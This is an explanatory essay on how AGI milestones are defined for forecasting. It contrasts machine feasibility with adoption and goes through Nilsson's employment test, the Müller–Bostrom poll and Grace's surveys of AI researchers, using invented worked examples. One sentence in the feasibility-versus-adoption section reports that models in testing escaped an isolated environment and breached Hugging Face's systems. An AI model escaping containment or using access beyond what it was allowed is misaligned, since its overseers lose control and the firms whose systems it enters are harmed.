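# Defining a machine-intelligence milestone for forecasting: what machines can do versus what is adopted

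## What a milestone definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. It spread after 2002, when the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). Researchers, companies and governments now try to forecast when AGI will arrive, and they use these forecasts in planning investment, safety measures and labor policy.

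A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 50 percent chance by 2035. The event needs a threshold, which is a rule for deciding whether it has happened. Without one, nobody can score the forecast afterward, and two people who give dates twenty years apart may expect the same future and differ only in how they define the milestone.

People who use "human-level" as a threshold reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might have arrived with it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed outright. The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected testers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam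 Altman, had recently called the term AGI "very poorly defined", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had answered yes seven months before Astra. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, its evidence has three rising levels: conversation and basic literacy; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary discoveries, which the paper did not require because few humans make any.

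Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological test batteries, on the efficiency of learning new skills or on a graded scale of capability did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive because evidence that AI had replaced labor was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so others need to check the individual verdicts, but it is harder to dispute that the verdict varies with the definition.

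Humans are a poor unit of measurement. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. Machine skills also grow unevenly, so a machine with every human skill would be far better than people at many of them, as machines already are at arithmetic. For this reason, Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, objected that "human-level" suggests an even match that will probably never occur.

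### Five dates for one ability

A definition that fixes the task and the standard of work must still specify which event counts. A machine may do the task well once, in a developer's laboratory, at any cost. The task is feasible for machines at a stated cost when someone could build a system that does it for that amount, whether or not anyone builds or uses one. The system becomes available when outsiders can buy or use it. Adoption, which some writers call deployment, means that people and firms use it for the task in practice. Later still, its effects may appear in statistics on employment, wages or output.

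In an invented example, a lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a standard commercial contract, and a machine takes over the work in the following steps.

| Invented year | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A laboratory's machine drafts contracts as well as the lawyer, at $5,000 each | Ability shown once |
| 2029 | A machine of the same quality does it for $800 | Feasible below the lawyer's price |
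| 2030 | A company sells the system to law firms | Available |
| 2036 | Half of law firms use it | Adopted |
| 2040 | Official statistics show lawyers spending fewer hours on drafting | Effects visible |

Five forecasters who foresaw this history perfectly could give five different dates for when AI will draft contracts as well as a lawyer, with the earliest and latest thirteen years apart. The feasibility date is also less certain than it seems. If engineers could have built the $800 machine in 2028 but nobody paid them to, the task was feasible in 2028 even though no machine existed to show it. The first working machine therefore shows only that the task was feasible by that date, and it may have been feasible earlier.

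The gap between the first two rows has a precedent. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model took ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. It scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a task and 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a task, while people had solved the puzzles for roughly $5 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Fifteen months later, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) listed Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 84.7 percent at $0.17 a task and GPT-5.2 Pro with 90.5 percent at $11.64. Whether AI was cheaper than people therefore depended on the score required. It could also depend on how one calculated the cost of human work, which the same survey put at $0.30 to $0.60 a puzzle, for a minute or two at median wages. A machine that cost $2 a puzzle would be cheaper than a person by ARC Prize's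 figure and several times more expensive by the survey's.

Prices for a fixed level of performance tend to fall fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that they fell by a factor of five to ten a year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, the contract machine's fivefold disadvantage would vanish in about a year, well within the two years allowed in the invented example. But they also found that the price of running the newest models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. An ability that only the newest model has may therefore be expensive when it first appears, even while the price of existing abilities is falling.

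The public may get access to a capability days after a developer builds it, or much later. Axios reported that OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", but kept the model's strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had also slowed the release to add safety tests. A question about what the public can buy would have resolved "yes" later than one about what OpenAI had built, and for the cybersecurity functions it might never have done so.

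### The choices every definition makes

Besides picking an event, a definition has to settle which tasks to count or exclude, what share of the counted tasks the machine must do, which worker it must match, at what cost, whether one system must do everything, and who decides whether the threshold has been met. Writers often leave several of these choices unstated, even though they can determine the result.

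OpenAI's charter defines its milestone by "economically valuable work". That phrase leaves out unpaid activity, and its scope shifts with wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward, as the AI evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson told Information Age. Definitions also differ on physical work. Google DeepMind's framework, *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), leaves it out, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each such choice reflects a view about which abilities matter, so technical progress cannot settle it.

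The required share of tasks matters most near the top of the range. Requiring "most" tasks is vague, but requiring "all" means that a trivial exception can keep the milestone from being met. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasts, describes machines that could replace waiters for all but a small number of customers who prefer a human. That exception is almost irrelevant, yet it would leave a strict requirement of full replacement unmet. A definition can avoid this problem by lowering the required share or by adding an exclusion clause, which sets aside tasks, or aspects of tasks, in which being human matters.

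Definitions differ widely in which people they compare machines to. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated individual and leaves out specialized know-how. It calls the result "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and says it does not directly predict automation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organization RAND, that some forecasters instead require a machine to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, a far higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses roughly the median individual of today. It specifies today because people with better tools can do more, so an undated human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, a human could match any machine by building that machine and using it.

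*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this comparison. It would grade a test question by the share *p* of the world's population able to answer it, and set the difficulty level at *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. "Human-level reasoning" then becomes a statement about a fraction of humanity. The weak point is the estimate of *p*, because test results exist for schoolchildren in certain countries and for volunteers, and a language model is used to extrapolate from them to everyone else. The extrapolations did well against subgroups for which real results existed, but this doesn't show that they are accurate for people who never took the tests.

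A milestone definition can ignore cost, or it can require the machine to cost no more than a human worker. AI Impacts considers an AI that can do everything a person can, at any price, relevant to how people will react to it and whether it might acquire resources by illicit means. It considers the version that costs no more than a human relevant to labor replacement and very fast economic growth.

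A definition also has to specify whether a single system must reach the milestone or many systems can reach it together. Thousands of specialized programs could together take over most office work even if none could apply what it learned in one job to another, the ability that Goertzel and other early users of the term AGI cared about. This would meet a definition that counts automated tasks but not one that requires generality. The human standard needs to be specified too. Most tests compare a single model with individual people, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity, a standard that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think is difficult or impossible to measure.

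Finally, somebody has to declare the threshold met. Aguilera Briones would examine who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. A company that profits from announcing AGI may still have written a sound definition, but its verdict deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. If the judge can change the rule after a forecast is made, the forecaster also has to predict what the judge will do.

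### Feasibility or adoption

The best-known survey definition, of high-level machine intelligence, ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It separates the two because adoption depends on much besides the machine. Licensing law, liability, prices, customers' habits and managers' patience all affect how many law firms use the contract machine in 2036. Someone who forecasts adoption has to forecast all of these too, and readers will mistake an error about regulation for one about AI.

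Some risks also arise before a system is widely used. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models still in testing had escaped an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios recalled in its report on Astra. A threshold based on sales or use would have given no warning of it.

Adoption is what changes people's working lives, and it can be observed, whereas feasibility has to be inferred from tests or from judgments about machines nobody has built. But measured adoption depends on what is counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure for the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms, with two other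 surveys from November 2025. In one, 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI at work, though only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. In the other, 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Much of this spread comes from firm size, since most firms are small and most employees work at large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same Census survey, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. The question's wording also affects the result. When the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled. A forecast that AI would reach half the economy by the end of 2025 was right on one of these measures and badly wrong on another,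 so a milestone based on adoption has to name its survey, unit and question.

### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate that capability, before any broad effect on society. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI starts to measurably affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. They give thresholds based on inputs, such as the computing power used in training, only a supplementary role, because inputs do not determine what a system can do and developers can arrange to stay below a limit.

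In the invented example, capability existence falls in 2027, deployment somewhere between 2030 and 2036, and transformation no earlier than 2040. No stage marks 2029, when the machine becomes cheaper than the lawyer. This omission matters for labor-market forecasts because few firms will replace a worker with something five times as expensive.

The length of the gaps between stages is an open question. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping to deploy itself, and they warn against assuming that the historical lags will hold.

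The scheme resolves some disagreements. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right, because AI researchers typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast transformation. The scheme also suggests different triggers for different policies. Safety and security measures have to respond to capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, while labor and education policy can follow economic effects as they appear. In wargaming exercises that RAND described in 2025, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

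## The employment test: whether a job could be automated

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader in AI research, proposed a threshold based on what machines can do, whether or not they are adopted. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, published in *AI Magazine* and excerpted by the Foresight Institute, proposes an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if an examiner who chats with it by text mistakes it for a person. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, so they could record partial success instead of only a pass or a fail, as in the Turing test.

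Nilsson listed 22 sample occupations from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to the slides for a later lecture, Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The 22 include geographer, financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so software without a robot body could score at most 14, or 64 percent. The Foresight Institute points out that one of the listed jobs, housekeeping cleaner, covers Wozniak's coffee test by itself.

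Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the employment test was far too difficult. He replied that humans do all the jobs in the test, so human-level AI must be able to do them too. Humans do these jobs collectively, but no one person is a geographer, a roofer's helper and a family counselor, so the test compares machines with the whole workforce, one job at a time.

### Why actual automation does not count

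As first stated, the test leaves it unclear whether machines must actually hold the jobs. Nilsson settled this later in the article, writing that "we can finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated". The test depends instead on "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". Luke Muehlhauser quotes this passage in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

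The employment test counts jobs that machines could do, rather than jobs they have taken over, partly because many present jobs will probably disappear, as buggy whip making did. That trade collapsed because cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, without any machine taking over the whip maker's work. Anyone counting jobs taken over must either credit machines with work they never did or drop the job from the list, which changes the fraction of jobs automated without any change in what machines can do. Whether engineers could build a whip-making machine does not depend on whether anyone still buys whips.

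In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) wrote that human-level AI implies at least "knowing how to build" machines that can do what employers now pay people to do. This wording doesn't require anyone to build or sell such a machine. The word "now" ties the standard to the jobs of a particular time, and "pay" excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

Nilsson kept his views about adoption separate from his test. He thought the prospect of replacing expensive workers would keep researchers trying to automate human skills. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, he predicted that businesses would not hesitate to substitute cheaper machines for people. The first claim is about why people will build human-level AI, and the second is about what they will do with it. The essay also raised the required share of tasks, apparently in passing. In 2005 Nilsson had written that human-level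 AI would make it possible to automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", but in the essay a machine must be able to perform every task a human can.

The word "acceptably" can still make the test depend on adoption, because Nilsson's central passage does not specify who has to accept the work. Suppose a machine gives couples advice as good as a counselor's, but most couples refuse to confide in it. If acceptable work means good advice, the machine can do the job. If the couples decide what is acceptable, it can't, and a forecaster has to predict their attitudes as well as the technology.

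*Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 blog post, takes the opposite approach to Nilsson's by defining human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop employing people to do it. This makes the threshold concrete, since one can check whether people still do the work. But the post lists reasons why counting displaced workers would give too late a date: employers may be slow to trust a machine with unfamiliar weaknesses, the task may belong to a larger job that machines can't do, and regulations may require a licensed person. The count can also give too early a date, because a machine that is worse than a worker may still displace that worker if it is cheap and fast enough, though the author expects this to be uncommon. These errors do not cancel predictably, which supports Nilsson's decision to leave actual automation out.

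### Testing a job that no machine holds

The employment test counts jobs that machines could do, whether or not employers have automated them, so it can't be scored from payroll records. Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's license. He considered this a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train for all of them much faster than a person. Of the four definitions of AGI he compared, Muehlhauser ranked the employment test as apparently the hardest, above the Turing test, the coffee test and earning a degree at a human university, and he adopted it as his working definition.

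Exams designed for people may be poor evidence of what machines can do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that their designers assume every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner, for instance, doesn't check whether the candidate can recognize a child in a Halloween costume. A machine could therefore pass the exam without being able to do the job. *Beyond the Turing Test* instead proposes trial projects that take a skilled person hours or days, but leaves unsolved the problem of designing one for jobs that consist mostly of dealing with coworkers or customers. Several of Nilsson's 22 occupations are like this, including receptionist, retail salesperson and tour guide.

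### One teachable system or many special-purpose ones

Nilsson wanted researchers to reach this goal by developing general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than building a special-purpose system for each job. An educable system would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn. He had posed a similar challenge in 1996, to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Its builders could not foresee every request, so the robot would have to learn some tasks from the people who worked there.

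In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's statement as a practical goal for AGI research because they thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible. They illustrated the lack of generality with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but whose technology would have needed significant reprogramming, as well as new training, for use in insurance or call centers.

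The employment test counts jobs, so a collection of specialized programs could pass it without any teachable system. The two would differ when a new occupation arose, because a teachable system might learn it within weeks, while the collection would need a new program. A forecaster who expects specialized programs will probably expect the fraction of jobs that could be automated to rise job by job, while one who expects a teachable system may expect little change for years and then a rapid rise.

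### The Müller–Bostrom poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a similar idea in a survey. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when a "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

Müller and Bostrom coined the term because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" might have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions, and "human-level intelligence" was elusive and provoked resistance. Defining it by behavior also let them avoid saying what intelligence is. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded the expert to answer anyway.

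The choice of threshold shifted forecasts by up to 15 years in an earlier survey that Müller and Bostrom describe. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants gave even odds that a machine could pass third-grade exams by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people, and 170 (31 percent) replied. The respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that HLMI would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

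| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

Respondents from the AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of the replies and strongly influenced the headline date of 2040. The other three groups gave medians eight to ten years later. The mean for a 50 percent chance was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average.

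The poll was about when HLMI would *exist*, which differs slightly from Nilsson's question of whether people would know how to build it. The poll's definition also describes a single machine that can carry out most professions, so a collection of specialized programs would pass Nilsson's test but arguably wouldn't meet this definition.

### Two readings of "most professions"

Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most". They could have meant most professions, counting each one once, or the professions in which most working people are employed.

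An invented economy of 100 workers in ten professions shows the difference. Retail sales and care work employ 30 people each, and eight small professions employ five each. Machines match people in another small profession every two years from 2028 to 2042, then in retail sales in 2045 and care work in 2060.

| Year | Latest profession matched | Professions matched | Workers in them |
|---|---|---|---|
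| 2038 | Sixth small profession | 6 of 10 | 30 of 100 |
| 2042 | Eighth small profession | 8 of 10 | 40 of 100 |
| 2045 | Retail sales | 9 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
| 2060 | Care work | 10 of 10 | 100 of 100 |

If "most" means more than half, machines can do most professions in 2038 but can't do the professions of most workers until 2045. If it means at least 90 percent, the dates are 2045 and 2060. Two respondents who expected the same progress could therefore give dates 22 years apart. The order can also reverse. If machines had mastered retail sales in 2029 and care work in 2031, they would have been able to do the professions of most workers in 2031, three years before they could do most professions.

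Another weakness of counting professions is that the total depends on who drew up the list. If officials split nursing into ten specialties, nursing counts ten times, although nobody's work has changed. Nilsson's fraction of jobs has the same problem.

The word "profession" is ambiguous too. It can mean any occupation or only those that need long training, such as law and medicine. Some respondents to the poll may have had the narrower sense in mind. Only 4.1 percent chose robotics when asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, which seems low if the machine has to wash dishes and repair roofs. This is weak evidence, however, because 34.9 percent chose "embodied systems", which overlaps with robotics.

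Taken literally, "typical human" sets a low bar. A typical human can't perform surgery, so a machine could match one at surgery and still be useless in a hospital. Respondents presumably thought of a typical surgeon, but they had to infer this from the definition. *Beyond the Turing Test* explicitly compares machines with the people who currently do the work, who are generally better at it than the average person.

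### What the respondents had to guess

Neither Nilsson's test nor the HLMI definition has a cost condition. In the earlier invented example, the contract-drafting machine matched the lawyer in 2027 at five times the lawyer's price and became cheaper than the lawyer in 2029. Under both wordings, the machine can do the job in 2027. But a respondent who thought of professions as paid work might reasonably have assumed that a machine too expensive to hire did not count, and would have answered 2029. The published answers don't show which respondents made that assumption.

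Neither wording has an exclusion clause, so respondents also had to decide how to count priests, judges and other workers whose jobs may require being human. With "most", this often makes little difference, because a few such professions can't block the milestone, but it matters a lot when they employ many people. If families in the invented economy insisted on human carers, and a respondent concluded that machines could not do the job, machines would never reach 90 percent of workers. Later surveys of AI researchers kept the name HLMI but required machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers.

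Toby Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's original definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a survey in early 2017. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he suspected that the AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's poll had made its dates too early. The median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Among several hundred readers of the news site The Conversation, it was 2039, almost the same as in the earlier poll. The enthusiasts can't account for the whole gap between the earlier poll and Walsh's experts, because Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, only 29 of whom replied, also gave a date 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. Walsh's respondents had also just judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades,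 and those who named fewer tended to give later dates for HLMI.

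## High-level machine intelligence in the surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, that asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. In these surveys, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are also told to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as acceptance as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives this wording for the 2023 survey, and the 2022 survey used it too.

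In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) say they made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding. Machines had to do every task, not just "most human professions", and do it better than humans and at lower cost, not just "at least as well". They expected easier definitions to produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Yet Walsh's survey used the easier definition, and its two groups of experts gave medians four and eight years later than the median of 2057 in Grace's 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question almost identical to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that their result was robust, although their own definition was much more demanding. Perhaps many respondents gave a date for a general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the exact terms. The two surveys also drew on different groups of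 experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The definition, clause by clause

"Unaided" rules out teams of people and machines. If the contract-drafting machine from the earlier example handles 95 contracts in 100 by itself and needs a lawyer for the other five, it doesn't qualify, however much money it saves. It is less clear how much other human involvement the word rules out. People repair the machine's hardware and run the power stations that supply it, but respondents presumably ignored that. It is harder to say whether the machine is unaided if a lawyer reads every contract because the firm's insurer insists, but never finds a mistake.

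The word "unaided" also applies only to the machines. Human workers may use any tools, including, on a literal reading, the machine they are being compared with. A lawyer who uses the machine and corrects its occasional errors will produce better contracts than the machine alone. On that reading, machines pass the quality test only when human corrections no longer improve the work.

The definition doesn't list the tasks that "every task" covers, and a single exception means the milestone has not been reached. Because "machines" is plural, a collection of specialized programs can qualify, as in Nilsson's employment test. "Every task" should include physical work, since wiring a house is a task in any ordinary sense. But after trying out the questions on test respondents, Grace and colleagues thought people might have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they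 read about tasks. Anyone who did so was forecasting a milestone that doesn't require robots, which could plausibly come years earlier.

A machine has to meet both conditions in "better and more cheaply." One that drafts slightly worse contracts for a tenth of a lawyer's price fails, even if most law firms have already adopted it. The clause also doesn't specify which human workers the machine has to outperform. If careful lawyers make a serious mistake in 2 contracts out of 100 and careless ones in 8, a machine that makes one in 4 is better than some lawyers and worse than others.

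### How much time and money "feasible" allows

The same surveys define feasibility much more precisely for single tasks. In 2023 respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website from scratch. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory with as many resources as any could get AI to do it in under a year, and respondents were to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to. This rule specifies who does the work and how long they have. It also limits the budget, but only loosely, because the amount the richest labs can spend grows each year.

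The HLMI question doesn't specify how much time or money building the machines may take. Suppose that in 2030 engineers know how to build machines for every task, but the work would take ten years and cost $2 trillion. If "feasible" allows unlimited time and money, HLMI arrives in 2030. If it allows one year, HLMI arrives in about 2039, and only if somebody has paid for the previous nine years of work. If "can accomplish" describes machines that already exist, the date is 2040. The companion question on full automation of labor rules out this last reading because it is about whether machines "could be built", but the HLMI definition lacks that phrase.

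A date for when a machine becomes feasible is meaningless without some limit on the time and money available to build it. Human brains are physical systems that already do every human task, so a respondent could argue that a machine able to do the same has always been feasible, given enough centuries and money. Respondents must have assumed some limit, but the surveys did not ask what it was.

If the one-year rule were applied to HLMI, the definition would also need to specify whether the year and the budget cover one task or the whole list. In an economy with 10,000 tasks, a leading laboratory might be able to automate any one of them within a year for $100 million. Each task would then pass the rule, but automating all of them would cost $1 trillion, more than the laboratory has.

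Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The simpler explanation is that respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to move. HLMI's looser definition may also have made its forecasts less stable.

### Why "more cheaply" has no fixed baseline

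The instruction to think about feasibility is meant to keep adoption out of the forecast, but the cost condition makes the forecast depend on adoption anyway, because wages and machine prices both change once people start using the machines. In the earlier example, the contract machine became cheaper than the lawyer in 2029. The table continues that example with invented prices for later years. The machine drafts better contracts than the lawyer throughout.

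| Situation | Lawyer's price | Machine's price | Is the machine cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms have not yet bought the machine | $1,000 | $800 | Yes |
| Many firms use it, and lawyers cut their prices to keep clients | $700 | $800 | No |
| Makers produce the machine in volume | $700 | $400 | Yes |
| Other industries compete for the same computer chips | $700 | $900 | No |

The answer changes three times, although the machine's ability to draft contracts stays the same. To estimate when machines will become cheaper, a respondent has to predict how lawyers will react to competition and how many other industries will want chips, which are questions about adoption and its effects.

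Automation can also raise wages. Suppose a home carer earns $20 an hour and a robot that does the job better costs $35. If automation elsewhere makes families richer and they compete for scarce carers, the wage might reach $40. The robot would then be cheaper than the carer, even if robotics had not improved. Because automation can push wages either way, no simple correction to the forecast will remove the problem.

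If development costs count, whether a machine is cheaper than a worker can depend on how widely it is adopted. A system that costs $500 million to develop and $50 a contract to run has a full cost of $1,050 a contract if customers order 500,000 contracts, and $150 if they order five million. It would undercut a lawyer who charges $1,000 a contract only at the higher volume. The definition doesn't specify whether "more cheaply" includes development costs or which country's workers set the price, and the respondents in 2016 came from 43 countries.

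The definition could hold the human cost constant by requiring machines to cost less than American workers did in a set year, such as 2026, adjusted for inflation. If the human cost is fixed at $1,000, the contract machine is cheaper in all four rows of the table. The definition also needs to hold the machine's cost constant, by stating either the prices of chips and electricity or the number of units over which to spread development costs.

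By 2045, wages from 2026 may be a poor guide to whether a firm would save money by replacing its staff, and occupations that appear after 2026 will have no 2026 wage. Current wages would be better for forecasting employment, but a fixed 2026 wage is better for a milestone meant to track what machines can do, because a later fall in lawyers' fees can't reverse the milestone once it is met.

### Abilities that improve only through use

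Adoption can return by another route when a machine needs experience that only widespread use provides. Suppose a home-care robot makes a serious mistake in 8 of every 1,000 visits after its developer has logged 10,000 practice visits, and that each tenfold increase in experience halves the rate. After *N* visits, the number of mistakes per 1,000 visits is

*e*(*N*) = 8 × 2<sup>−log<sub>10</sub>(*N*/10,000)</sup>.

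Human carers make one such mistake per 1,000 visits. To match them, the robot must halve its error rate three times, which would take about ten million visits. A developer would need 50 years to reach that total with 100 test robots, each making 2,000 visits a year, but only one year with 5,000 robots in customers' homes.

Whether the robot is feasible at the start depends on how the developer is allowed to gather experience. At $100,000 each, 5,000 robots cost $500 million, which a rich developer could pay without selling any. The robot would then be roughly on the borderline of feasibility under the one-year rule. But the robots make more mistakes than human carers throughout that year, so families might turn them away and regulators might forbid the trial. If they did, whether the robots ever gained the ability would depend on a decision about adoption.

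How much this problem matters in practice depends on how many abilities machines can learn only in this way. Simulation or recordings of human carers might replace most of the visits. Office work raises a similar question when an AI system has to learn a firm's own procedures. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and counts training for specific uses as part of a later "diffusion gap" before AI does half of them. An AI system that needed six months inside a firm before it could do a job well would therefore already count as AGI. The HLMI definition leaves unclear whether that system counts as able to do the job better than a worker from its first day or only after the six months.

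Stating a development budget would settle such cases. Given $1 billion, two years, and permission to run paid trials but not to sell the product, the robot's developer could get the ten million visits. With $100 million, it could buy only 1,000 robots and would need five years to get the visits, so the robot would not count. The choice of budget is arbitrary, but forecasters would at least all use the same one. The budget can't be large enough to put a robot in every home, because that would amount to adoption even if the developer called it a trial.

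One wording that includes both repairs is "For each task that American workers did for pay in 2026, a developer with $1 billion and two years, including paid trials but no sales, could build a machine that does it better than the median worker and at a lower running cost than that worker's 2026 wage." This specifies the comparison worker, the wage and a separate development budget for each task, but not the prices of chips and electricity. It is much harder to understand than the original, and respondents spent only about a quarter of an hour on the entire survey.

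### Who answered

The 2016 survey went to all authors who published at two major machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015. Grace's team contacted 1,634 of them, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey repeated almost all the questions with recent authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added four more publication venues and got 2,778 replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (journal version 2025) and found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others. The larger pool therefore probably doesn't explain the change in dates.

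Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019 that is not part of this series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they reworded many of the questions, which means much of their data can't be compared directly with data from the other surveys.

Each respondent saw a random selection of questions, and 1,714 people answered the ones used for the 2023 HLMI forecast. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says that the team tested the questions by having people take the survey and explain aloud what they thought each one meant. This kind of testing can reveal confusing wording, but it can't show what budget or wage thousands of later respondents assumed.

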